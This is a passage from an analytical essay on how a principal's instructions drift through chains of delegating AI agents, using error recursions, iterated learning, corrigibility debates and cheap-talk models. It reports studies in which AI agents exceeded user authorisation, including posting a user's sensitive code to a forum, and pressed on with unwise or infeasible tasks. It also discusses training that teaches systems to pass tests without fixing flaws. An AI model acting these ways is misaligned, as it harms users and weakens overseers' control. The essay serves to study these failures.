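Fan and colleagues conclude that this rules out exponential growth of errors. But the linear ceiling follows from the definition of the score, since a sum of T numbers that are each at most 1 can't exceed T. The scores are also never negative, so a later one can't cancel an earlier one. Each response counts as right or wrong against the facts expected for its own query. If an agent had already replaced the novel *The Night We Met* with the song, a correct release date for the song could score as undistorted. The analysis therefore doesn't bound interpretive error as a principal would measure it.

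The deviation bound is proven, but it is loose for chains of realistic length. With α = 1, β = 0.7 and B = 1, it allows a deviation of about 34 after ten calls at 95% confidence, even though total distortion cannot exceed 10. At the experiments' average distortion of about 0.5 per call, the bound rules out no possible total until a chain has about 450 calls.

The experiments used three small open models and tools that always returned the same answer to the same query. After ten calls, the average total was between 4.9 and 5.3 for each model, with a standard deviation below 0.5 across 50 chains. The longest chains had 60 calls, with six chains per setting, and the total kept rising at about the same rate. This supports linear growth in the chosen score, but the rate depends heavily on which score is used. For Mistral-7B, one of the three models, the total after 30 calls was 27 when only facts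 counted and 5 when only embedding distance counted.

The tests do less to support the theory. Fan and colleagues compare the results with a much narrower "calibrated" envelope, which for ten calls replaces the theorem's correction factor of 17.8 with 0.096. Even that formula does not seem to produce the published envelopes. For 30 calls, its deviation term alone is at least 13.4, but one reported envelope is only 10.19, even though it also includes the expected total. The tests also give little independent support to the fading assumption, because the estimates of β, which lie between 0.68 and 0.71, come from query sequences that the experimenters generated with β set to 0.7.

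### When cancellation would fail in an AI relay

The square-root law holds only if errors average zero at every layer. Even careful copying may not meet this condition. In one version of the handaxe task, the picture to be adjusted began at the full height of the screen, and the average size drifted upwards by more than chance would explain. Kempe and colleagues caution that the tablet may have caused the drift. A prompt template could plausibly have a similar effect on a language model, and if a bias repeats at every layer, its total eventually exceeds the accumulated random error.

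The derivation also requires errors at different layers to be unrelated, so that the products of pairs of errors average zero. Each person in the handaxe chains took part only once, but a relay may run the same model at every layer, so the same kinds of misreading can recur.

Finally, the law holds only if no layer reacts to the error it receives. A layer told to apply a caution of 90 to routine supplier contracts might find that odd and lower it, which would make a smaller than 1. Evidence from real handaxes suggests that similar corrections can happen over long periods. Kempe and colleagues compared their model with measurements of 2,601 handaxes made over about 1.2 million years. With the copying error they had measured, the model would take under 200 generations, or about 4,000 years, to produce more variation in length than the real tools show. One explanation they offer is that a handaxe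 had to fit the hand. Another is that makers learned a good size by using the tools, so they had a standard besides the example they copied.

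## The view that every layer errs in the same direction

Random errors partly cancel, but a shared tendency does not. Suppose that every layer makes the board's instruction slightly more cautious than the version it received. With a = 1 in the recursion, every layer adds b to the error, and the noise adds nothing on average. After n restatements,

average error = n·b

In the contract review b is 2 points, so eight layers turn the board's 60 into an average of 76. Single chains still scatter around that average, and the typical size of the whole error comes from the average of its square:

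average of eₙ² = n²·b² + n·σ²

The first term comes from bias and the second from noise. Because the bias term grows faster, it eventually overtakes the noise term, and the two are equal at

n = (σ/b)²

With σ = 5 and b = 2, this is 6.25, so bias accounts for most of the error from the seventh layer on.

| Layers (n) | Accumulated bias | Typical noise | Typical total error | Chance of too much caution |
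|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 66% |
| 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 71% |
| 4 | 8 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 79% |
| 8 | 16 | 14.1 | 21.4 | 87% |

(The last column assumes normally distributed noise.)

Someone who checked only the first restatement would have little reason to suspect a bias, since a third of such restatements err towards too little caution. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, where a text's reading difficulty held steady after one pass through a language model but changed dramatically over a long chain.

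Restating one text repeatedly can reveal such a bias before anyone builds the chain. The average shift over m restatements has a standard error of σ/√m, which equals b when m = (σ/b)², the same number as the crossover depth. With about four times as many restatements, or 25 in the example, the bias is two standard errors from zero. Averaging several chains cannot replace this test, because it would leave the 16 points of bias at layer eight unchanged.

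### Where a constant bias could come from

Language models often drop qualifications when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for claims that had lost their quantities ("60% of patients" becoming "patients"), moved from the past to the present tense, or turned from findings into recommendations. The odds of such a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. For full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high as in summaries by human experts. Prompting the models to avoid inaccuracies made such conclusions more common. However, none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

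Requirements can weaken in the same way. When Sun and colleagues put prohibitions through several rounds of simulated compression, 97.2% lost their force. Ordinary handoffs may preserve far more of them, because the study's prompts set up the conditions and a single response simulated all the rounds. The scoring had no category for prohibitions that became stricter, so the result can't show how often errors go in that direction.

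An agent may also take the principal's silence as permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested four models on 286 tasks, each with a defined set of actions outside the user's instruction. In one task, the user wanted an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posted a reply there containing the user's sensitive code without authorisation. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and extra reasoning effort made almost no difference. The rate was 14.0% when agents consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they did not, but a layer deep in a chain may have no user to consult.

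Some agents continue with a task when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that were ambiguous, contradictory, infeasible or unwise in context. On average, the models pursued the goal anyway in 80.8% of cases. The researchers designed the tasks to elicit this behaviour, so it would probably be less common in ordinary work.

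The studies of overstepping and of pressing on measured what single agents did, not how they restated a task for others. If agents restate tasks with the same bias, it would be towards less caution, and the board's 60 would become 44 instead of 76. None of these studies establishes that the bias stays the same size from layer to layer. For qualifications it can't, because once "60% of patients" has become "patients", no later summary can drop the 60% again.

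### A pull towards a default

A bias of that kind weakens as the text approaches the form the model favours. The simplest way to represent this is to give each layer a default, the version towards which it tends whatever it receives. Each layer then closes a fixed fraction, 1 − a, of the remaining gap. If D is the distance from the original to the default,

eₖ = a·eₖ₋₁ + (1 − a)·D

This is the recursion from before with b = (1 − a)·D. Since every layer multiplies the gap by a, the gap after n layers is aⁿ·D, and the error is whatever part of D the chain has already covered:

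eₙ = D·(1 − aⁿ)

Suppose a = 0.8 and the layers' default level of caution is 90, which is 30 points above what the board wants. The first layer adds 6 points, the second 4.8 and the eighth only 1.3.

| Layers (n) | Error with a pull towards 90 | Error with a constant bias of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 8 |
| 8 | 25.0 | 16 |
| 20 | 29.7 | 40 |

The pull does most of its damage early, and the constant bias overtakes it only at the fifteenth layer.

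Perez and colleagues use the same algebra to define an attractor, a version that repeated restatement tends towards. They fit a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the initial text. If the line has intercept I and slope s, the attractor lies at I/(1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. Their slope covers a whole chain of 50 steps. If every step follows the same rule, a slope of 0.5 means a = 0.986 per step, so a pull of only 1.4% per step halves the initial differences between texts by the end of the chain.

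### The iterated-learning theorem

A default can also arise from sensible inference. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies chains in which each person learns a language from the previous person's utterances. In a delegation chain, the language corresponds to the task as a layer understands it, and the utterances correspond to the restated brief.

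Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), the probability it gives to each possible task h before reading anything. After receiving a message d, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h)·P(h) / P(d)

Each learner reads a message and updates its probabilities for what the task might be. It then picks a task at random according to these updated probabilities, called the posterior, and writes a message about that task for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of each interpretation converges on its prior probability, whatever the first message was.

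The first step of the proof is to show that a chain that has reached the prior stays there. Suppose one learner's interpretation follows the prior. That learner then sends message d with probability P(d), the sum of P(d | h)·P(h) over all tasks h. The next learner arrives at h with probability equal to the sum of P(h | d)·P(d) over all messages d. By Bayes' rule, this equals the sum of P(d | h)·P(h) over all messages, which is P(h) because the probabilities of all the messages about h add up to one. The second step is a standard result about Markov chains, processes in which each state depends only on the one before. If such a process can get from any state to any other and does not cycle, it approaches a single distribution from every starting point. Here that distribution is the prior, and the distance from it shrinks geometrically. Intuitively, this happens because every layer applies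 the prior again, while the principal's message enters the chain only once.

In the example of the board's ban on contacting suppliers, suppose each layer expects such a ban in 30% of contract reviews, and any restatement has a 10% chance of giving the wrong impression. If the board wants the ban, the probability that a layer understands this correctly is 72% at the first layer, 45% at the third and 31% at the eighth. If the board does not want a ban, the eighth layer still believes there is one with a probability of 30%, so the board's wishes have almost no influence on what the eighth layer believes. This is again a pull towards a default, with a = 0.6.

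Clearer messages delay this outcome without changing it. With a 1% chance of a wrong impression, the ban has a 78% chance of reaching the eighth layer, but by the hundredth layer that chance is back to 31%. A larger range of possible tasks adds little delay. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), Rafferty and colleagues showed that in a simple model with N possible languages, the number of rounds before learning stops grows only as log N · log log N. Squaring N would slightly more than double the number of rounds.

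The theorem depends on several conditions:

- All layers share the same prior and the same way of writing.
- Each layer sees only the message from the layer before, with no other evidence about the task.
- Each layer correctly judges how likely the previous one was to phrase a given task in a given way.
- Every interpretation can eventually lead to every other. If the layers copied the ban word for word and never misread it, this condition would fail and the ban would survive indefinitely.
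- Each layer samples from its posterior instead of choosing the most probable task.

The last condition strongly affects the outcome. In the example, a layer that always chose the most probable task would believe the message it received. The ban would then reach the eighth layer with a probability of 58%, and in the long run the figure would settle at 50% rather than the prior's 30%. If a fifth of restatements left the question open, layers would assume the more common case whenever they received one, and the long-run figure would drop to 22%. If layers expected such a ban in only 5% of reviews, the wording could never outweigh the prior, so the first layer would drop the ban. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that choosing the most probable hypothesis still favours hypotheses with high prior probability, but that the outcome also depends on how much information each message carries.

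### Uses of the theorem with language models

Language models can behave this way without applying Bayes' rule exactly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work by Ferdinand and colleagues in which non-Bayesian learners, trained by gradient-based optimisation, showed the same dynamics. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* uses the theory to interpret loops that alternate between text and images.

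Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the theorem to estimate GPT-4's priors. They gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and the model predicted again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each of several quantities, and the answers settled within one to eleven steps. The settled answers reflect a prior only if the model's use of its prompt resembles Bayesian inference, as Zhu and Griffiths assume.

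Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found an exception. They gave models the results of ten coin flips, asked for a prediction for the next 100, and used the answer to simulate ten new flips. GPT-4o mini mostly repeated the proportion it had seen. A chain of such answers varies randomly until it reaches all heads or all tails, then stays there. If it starts with three heads in ten, it ends at all heads 30% of the time, so the end still depends on the start. Looking only at the end states could wrongly suggest that the model expects completely biased coins. Cui and Yu recommend starting chains from several different values. When they did, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers centred on a fair coin regardless of the start.

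In both studies a program produced half of every step and the messages were single numbers, which is very unlike an agent writing a brief. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied a more similar case. Eight agents in turn each played one round of a game with hidden rules and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. With all six models, the chain learned less than a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history. After eight rounds the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. Liu found that most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and interprets this as a version of the loss of evidence that iterated learning predicts. But the experiment does not test convergence on a prior, because every agent gathered fresh evidence by playing and the chain still made progress.

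### What each version assumes of an AI relay

The linear law assumes that each layer makes the same change whatever it receives. This can't continue indefinitely on a scale that ends at 100, since at 2 points per layer the board's 60 would reach the maximum after 20 layers. The law also requires every layer to err in the same direction. This is more plausible if they all run the same model, since Perez and colleagues found that some models lengthened texts and others shortened them.

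If the error is instead a pull, the layers share a default and each one moves the message towards it, by more when the message is further away. A pull and a constant bias can be hard to tell apart in a short chain. A pull of 5% per layer towards a default 40 points away moves the message 2 points at the first layer and 13.5 points after eight layers, compared with 16 for a constant bias of 2 points a layer. The noise in a single chain would hide that difference. Starting chains from different levels of caution is a better test, because a constant bias shifts them all equally while a pull brings them closer together.

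Because of that convergence, a chain can lose the original request completely even though its error is bounded. With a default of 90 and a = 0.8, the average error for a board that wants 60 cannot exceed 30 points. After eight layers, that board's review agent ends up at 85, while a board that wants 20 gets 78. The requests were 40 points apart, but the results are less than 7 points apart because each layer multiplies the difference by a, much as each layer in the clause model multiplies the surviving share by p. After 20 layers the difference is half a point, and the agent is about equally cautious whatever its board asked for. The same chain would be almost perfectly accurate for a board that wanted 88, so a developer who tests a relay only on ordinary requests could miss the loss.

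## The view that later layers correct earlier mistakes

A pull helps the principal if it is towards what the principal meant. Suppose that each layer in the board's contract review can tell roughly how cautious the board wants to be, and undoes half of the error it receives (a = 0.5 in the recursion) before adding its own. With a bias of 2 points, the average error is 2 after the first layer, 3 after the second (half of 2, plus 2) and 3.5 after the third. It never exceeds 4, because at 4 a layer would remove 2 points and add 2.

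In general, the average error after n layers is the sum of a geometric series:

average error = b·(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = b·(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a)

If a is below 1 in size, aⁿ shrinks towards zero and the average error tends to b/(1 − a). Each layer multiplies the variance it receives by a² and adds σ², so the variance tends to σ²/(1 − a²) and the spread around the average to σ/√(1 − a²). In the example the limits are 4 points for the average and about 5.8 for the spread, and the chain has practically reached both by the fourth layer.

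| Layers (n) | Typical total error, a = 0.5 | Typical total error, a = 0.9 | Typical total error, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 15.4 | 21.4 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 20.9 | 45.8 |

Contraction limits the error but does not remove it, and the limit may be too high to help. With a = 0.9, the typical error levels off at 23 points, which is higher than the error from eight layers with no correction.

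The limit also depends on how layers correct errors. A layer that halves every error and a layer that completely removes half of all errors but misses the rest both have an average carry-over of 0.5, and the average error is 4 points with either. But the spread is larger with the second kind of layer, at 7.6 points compared with 5.8, because some errors pass through several layers untouched.

### Why a chain might correct itself

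Layers share a good deal of background knowledge with the principal, so an agent that receives a caution level of 95 for routine supplier contracts has reason to doubt it. A layer can also notice when two clauses conflict. If it is told to ask about every doubtful term but the board allows only three days for 400 contracts, it can tell that one of the clauses is wrong. If it can't work out which one, it may be able to ask, as some agents did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

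Even partial correction can limit the error. A layer may overlook a shift of 5 points but is more likely to notice one of 40. If so, a is close to 1 for small errors and falls as they grow, so the chain corrects large errors more than small ones. Small errors would persist, but they would rarely build up into large ones.

### The basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument about AI systems that build other AI systems. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct mistakes in it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will normally build successors that share the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that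 the overseer would want the approximation to get better.

Many imperfect starting points therefore lead to acceptable outcomes, and Christiano calls the set of these points a broad basin of attraction. He compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. The argument also covers compound agents, which become more capable by combining the work of many parts. Their values may drift in the process, but the agent keeps trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility.

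In the recursion, a basin is a range of errors within which a is below 1. Suppose layers halve any error of up to 20 points but mistake a larger one for what the board wants and stop correcting it. With normally distributed noise, about one layer in 360 produces an error above 20 points once the chain has settled. A chain of eight layers would leave the basin less than 2% of the time, but a chain of several hundred probably would leave it. This fits Christiano's suggestion that one can treat failures as discrete events instead of worrying about every slight shift.

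Christiano calls the argument informal and simplified. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, and that a system which has learned to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar conditions. The argument also concerns what an agent is trying to do, and a layer that wants to pass on the board's intent may still not know what that intent was.

In a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Christiano's compound agents. He rejects the assumption that any system composed of aligned subagents is aligned. His counterexample is a group of subagents that together carry out an advanced optimisation method none of them understands, so none can tell whether the whole system is using it for good or evil. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* expresses doubt that an overseer who works only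 on small pieces of a task would retain enough human understanding to be corrigible.

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that correction would stall before it had removed all the serious flaws. The basin argument relies on people finding and fixing flaws in an AI system with the system's help. Gillen compares this to building a cargo ship that the builders can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI system faces the equivalent of that storm after it has run large research projects, learned from them and helped to redesign itself. Gillen calls this change in conditions a distribution shift. Before the shift, the AI and its designers can only speculate about which flaws will appear. Training the AI against the flaws they can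 see may also teach it to pass the tests without removing the cause.

Gillen concludes that this path is almost certain to fail, although he grants that better tests and fixes improve the odds somewhat. He reached this estimate by imagining how future systems might work and counting the flaws that testing would miss, and he acknowledges that this method could overstate the risk. In the comments, a reader asked why an AI couldn't report problems as they emerged. Gillen agreed that there could be a middle ground but expected most of these problems to be hard to catch, often because they develop quickly.

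The objection is weaker for an ordinary delegation chain. A relay that restates a contract brief in an afternoon does not redesign itself, and its developer can test it on thousands of similar briefs. But the objection would still apply to a brief unlike any in the tests, where layers might miss an error they would have corrected in a familiar one.

### Noticing an error and replacing it

To correct a clause, a layer has to notice that something is wrong and then put the right content in its place. Let d be the chance that it notices and c the chance that its replacement is right. A wrong clause then recovers with probability r = d·c at each layer. If a correct clause survives with probability p, the share of correct clauses xₙ follows

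xₙ = p·xₙ₋₁ + r·(1 − xₙ₋₁)

and tends to r/(r + 1 − p) instead of zero. With p = 0.95 and layers that notice 20% of wrong clauses and always repair them, 82% are correct after eight layers, compared with 66% without any correction. If only a quarter of the replacements are right, the figure is 72%. Doubling the rate of noticing to 40% would then raise it only to 76%.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured similar quantities on mathematics and science questions. In some tests, three copies of a model debated their answers over five rounds, and in others a single model reviewed its own answer. The study counts any changed answer as a detection, even if the model changed it by chance. In the debates, the detection rate ranged from 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems to 21% for GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics. The share of changed answers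 that were wrong, which the study calls the conditional miscorrection rate, was between 53% and 94% in all 14 combinations of model, test and method.

Nilayam and colleagues infer that adding agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy unless this rate falls, but that does not follow from the rate alone. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged, so corrections raise accuracy unless the agents also replace correct answers with wrong ones. The study reports that fewer than 2% of changes do this, but its accuracy figures suggest a higher share. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. This should have raised its accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 2. Unreadable answers, which the study kept below 6%, could explain only part of the difference.

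The miscorrection rate therefore probably includes many correct answers that became wrong. If so, it overstates how often a model fails to repair an error. In a delegation chain, these answers would count as new errors, which raise b or σ. The rate is also of little use for instructions that specify a degree, such as how cautious to be. If the board wants a caution level of 60 and a layer changes 80 to 70, the new level is still wrong, but the layer has halved the error.

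Two debates in the study did improve accuracy by more than 5 points, mostly in the first round. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that this came from majority voting among the three agents, which a single chain doesn't have. Every agent also had the question itself, whereas a layer in a relay may have only a damaged restatement of it. But the models were small or are now outdated, and the researchers turned off Gemini's reasoning mode, so newer models may correct more mistakes.

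Errors can also become harder to notice as they move down a chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 errors at the start of a financial analysis that four agents carried out in sequence. The agents turned raw figures into calculations, the calculations into prose and the prose into approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth. The share that went undetected rose from 24.6% at the first boundary between agents to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third.

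If these escape rates worked like carry-over factors, a would rise along the chain. With a bias of 2 points per layer, a constant factor of 0.246 would keep the average error below 3 points, while a constant 0.893 would let it approach 19. A limit calculated from the first handoff would be much too low for a longer chain. The escapes also may not be independent. Multiplying the three rates gives 10.6%, but 23.7% of the errors went completely undetected in the final output. The two figures may measure slightly different things, and some errors may also be hard to catch at every stage.

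In the same pipeline, 16.2% of errors survived when checkers could retrieve source material at every handoff. When they used the same tools only at the end, 58.4% survived, 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. Singh and Pawar recommend doing most of the checking at the first handoff, where three-quarters of the errors are still detectable.

### When errors breed errors

Layers may also make an error worse. An agent that receives an overly cautious brief might take the caution as a sign that the contracts are dangerous and add safeguards of its own. In the recursion, a is then above 1 and the average error after n layers is b·(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1), which grows exponentially. With a = 1.2, the board's 60 becomes 93 on average after eight layers, compared with 76 when layers pass errors on unchanged. The error soon stops growing because it reaches the end of the scale, where the instruction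 is already useless.

The idea that mistakes lead to further mistakes has a well-known precedent in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee on the program's performance worsens with the square of the task's length. A program trained on recordings of expert driving has few examples of driving near the verge, so if a small mistake takes it there, it is more likely to make another. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes the same mechanism, in which a small error leads to an unfamiliar state, where the program makes a larger error that leads to still less familiar states.

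Suppose that the program departs from the expert with probability ε at each of H steps, and that in the worst case it never recovers. A mistake at the first step spoils all H steps, a mistake at the second spoils H − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

ε·(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε·H·(H + 1)/2

which is never more than εH². It can't exceed H either, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound, up to a constant, as the smaller of H and εH². With a 1% error rate over 20 steps, up to 2.1 steps go wrong on average, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step.

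The bound is quadratic because it adds up the damage over the whole task, as one would for a driver who stays off the road after the first mistake. In a delegation chain, usually only the final result matters. In this worst case, the last step is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, as in the fixed-share rule. The quadratic bound therefore does not imply that the final brief's error grows with the square of depth.

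The bound also depends on whether recovery from a mistake is possible. In DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, the expert says what to do in situations the program itself has reached. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), this replaces H² with μH, where μ limits the extra loss from one mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, μ can be as large as H and the gain disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits* accordingly finds that asking the expert brings no improvement in the worst case.

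Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that early mistakes led language models to make further mistakes they would not otherwise have made. To measure this effect over several steps, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave models chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool returned a number, and the model had to choose the next tool based on whether that number was odd or even. They gave the model a correct history of earlier calls in one condition and its own history in the other.

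Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a success rate of 0.700 on tasks with a single call. On tasks with eight calls, its average success rate per call was 0.543 when it was given correct histories and 0.174 when it used its own. The drop from 0.700 to 0.543 reflects the longer context, and the drop from 0.543 to 0.174 reflects the model's earlier mistakes.

But very little of that gap need come from errors raising later error rates. Each tool calculated its output using constants that the model never saw, so after one wrong call the model had no way to find the number it should have been working with. The scoring compared each call with a fixed correct sequence, and none of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched it. Under simple compounding, where each call has a 0.543 chance of being right and one mistake makes all later calls wrong, the average success rate over eight calls would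 be about 0.15, slightly lower than the model achieved.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored each call by whether the model continued correctly from the number it actually had. On this measure, an earlier mistake reduced the success rate by 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for ALLaM 2 7B. These reductions are better evidence that one error makes later errors more likely, although both estimates are very uncertain. Stronger models made few mistakes, and Qwen3.6 27B made none in 298 calls with its own history, so the tasks can't show how such models behave after an error.

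### Where the right content comes from

The original scoring also could not detect recovery. A model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have produced the same results as one that never did, because neither could reproduce a number it had no way to obtain. Similarly, a layer in a relay has no means of recovering the principal's intent if nothing it receives distinguishes that intent from the error.

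The recursion makes the same requirement, though less visibly. Suppose a layer receives a caution level x and passes on a·x + c, where c is some constant. If the board wants T, the error that the layer passes on is

a·(x − T) + c − (1 − a)·T

The first part is the old error, scaled down by the factor a. The rest is zero only if c = (1 − a)·T, so the layer needs some knowledge of T to correct towards it. If c is the same whatever the board wants, the layer only pulls every brief towards its own default.

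How far a layer should correct the brief depends on the quality of its own evidence about T. If that evidence is independent of the brief and neither is biased, the most accurate estimate weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. The layer should halve the brief's error only if its evidence is as accurate as the brief. If the evidence has twice the standard deviation of the brief, the best carry-over factor is 0.8.

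For the usual parts of a task, a layer's background knowledge may be accurate enough. From it, the layer can infer how cautious most companies are about supplier contracts, or that a review normally has a deadline. It can't infer that this board distrusts one particular supplier. Another clause in the brief might reveal this, but that clause has passed through the same restatements and may be missing too. If so, the layer needs an answer from the board or access to its original request.

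## The view that intermediaries deviate for their own ends

A layer can also know exactly what the principal wants and pass on something else. Suppose that a manager in the board's contract review takes the blame for bad contracts but not for delays. The board asks for a caution level of 60, and the manager understands this but writes 70. The manager's interpretive error is zero, and the error begins with the next layer, which cannot know that the board asked for 60.

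In the earlier models, each layer has fixed fidelity, noise and bias. Deliberate deviation depends instead on what the layer could gain and how likely someone is to notice. If softening a clause saves the manager trouble worth €2,000, and discovery would cost €50,000, the manager gains on average by softening any clause with less than a 4% chance of being checked. If the board compares one of the 20 clauses, chosen at random, with the original, each has a 5% chance of being checked, so the manager loses on average by softening any of them. If the board always checks the deadline instead, the manager can safely soften the other 19. A manager who made only honest mistakes would make about as many under either policy.

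Deliberate deviations also need not cancel out. Managers who all answer for bad contracts will all add caution, although managers with opposed interests may offset one another. If each manager added 10 points and each reader took the brief at face value, the board's 60 would reach 100 at the fourth layer. The error would grow linearly, as it does with any constant bias. But a reader who knows what the managers want will not take the brief at face value.

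### Why the message becomes coarse

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens with such a reader. A sender has information that a receiver needs, and the receiver acts on the sender's message. Messages are free and non-binding, which economists call cheap talk. In the contract review, the sender is a manager who knows the board's level of caution, and the receiver is the agent that reviews the contracts and wants to apply exactly that level. Before it hears from the manager, the agent considers every level from 0 to 100 equally likely. The manager would like the agent to be g points more cautious than the board wants. Economists call g the sender's bias, but "preference gap" is clearer here because g is a difference in aims, not an error.

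With a gap of 10 points, the manager cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the agent believed the figure, the manager would add 10 to it. An agent that expected this would subtract 10, and the manager would then add 20. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, the sender (here, the manager) reveals only the range in which the true value lies.

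In this example there can be two ranges. The manager says "low" if the board wants less than 30 and "high" if it wants more, and the agent responds with the midpoint of the range, 15 or 65. If the board wants exactly 30, the manager would like 40, which is 25 points from both responses. The manager therefore prefers 15 when the board wants less than 30 and 65 when it wants more, and has no reason to misreport.

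A third range will not fit. At the boundary between a range of width w and a higher one of width w′, the midpoints lie w/2 below and w′/2 above. The manager's preferred level, g points above the boundary, is equally far from both only if

w′ = w + 4g

Each range must therefore be 40 points wider than the one below it, and three ranges would need more than 120 points.

Under this arrangement, boards that want 35, 60 or 95 all get 65. The errors average to zero over all boards because the agent allows for the manager's aims, but the agent loses detail about what each board wants. A constant bias would keep that detail and shift the average.

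Crawford and Sobel also found that, under some further assumptions, the receiver (here, the agent) does better when its preferences are closer to the manager's, if the two settle on the most detailed equilibrium available. They may not, because there is always also an equilibrium in which the agent ignores the manager. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof of the main theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theory has held up.

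### What a chain of self-interested managers lets through

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada extended the model in *Hierarchical cheap talk* (2013) to chains in which every intermediary may want to influence the final action. They first considered pure strategies, in which a player always responds to the same message in the same way. In pure-strategy equilibria, intermediaries cannot improve on direct communication between the two ends of the chain. Widening any intermediary's preference gap can only reduce the set of possible outcomes, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference.

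The reason is that a range gets through only if no intermediary gains by reporting a different one. Suppose that the board, whose aims match the review agent's, names only one of several equal ranges. A manager who hears a range with midpoint y would like y + g, so he gains nothing by reporting the next range up if its midpoint is at least 2g above y. If the gap g is 10 points, midpoints must be at least 20 points apart, so up to five ranges can get through.

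This is more than the two ranges that can be conveyed when the manager knows the exact level. A manager who knows that the board wants 39 gains by moving it into the next range up, but a manager who knows only that the board wants something between 20 and 40 does not.

| Extra caution the manager wants (g) | Ranges that get through if the manager knows the exact level | Typical error | Ranges that get through if the board names only a range | Typical error |
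|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 25 | 1 (no information) | 28.9 | 2 | 14.4 |

(Errors are in points, for the most detailed equilibrium, when the board is equally likely to want any level.)

The test does not depend on the length of the chain. If eight managers each want 10 extra points, all of them will pass on the same five ranges, and the error after eight layers is the same as after one. If one of the eight has a gap of 25, only two ranges get through, wherever that manager sits in the chain. A longer chain adds error only because it is more likely to include someone with a large gap. Mahzoon (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, reports a similar bottleneck in a related model. When the decision maker has only two possible actions, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information gets through,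 however many there are in total.

A second route can remove the bottleneck. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) adds intermediaries with a gap of 80 points to the two-range example above. In a chain, any one of them would change every "low" to "high". But if two of them receive the message separately and both report to the final agent, the agent can respond to contradictory reports with a caution level of 0, which both intermediaries would strongly dislike. Each then does best to report honestly as long as the other does. The arrangement fails if they can agree on a false report.

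### When noise helps

Noise can help communication when the sender has an agenda, whereas in the random-error model it can only hurt. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) studied the same kind of sender and receiver, but with some messages replaced at random. They assumed that the loss from an error equals its square and that all values are equally likely. Under these assumptions, they found that a small enough amount of noise can improve communication for almost every size of preference gap. At the right level, noise does as well as any communication device could.

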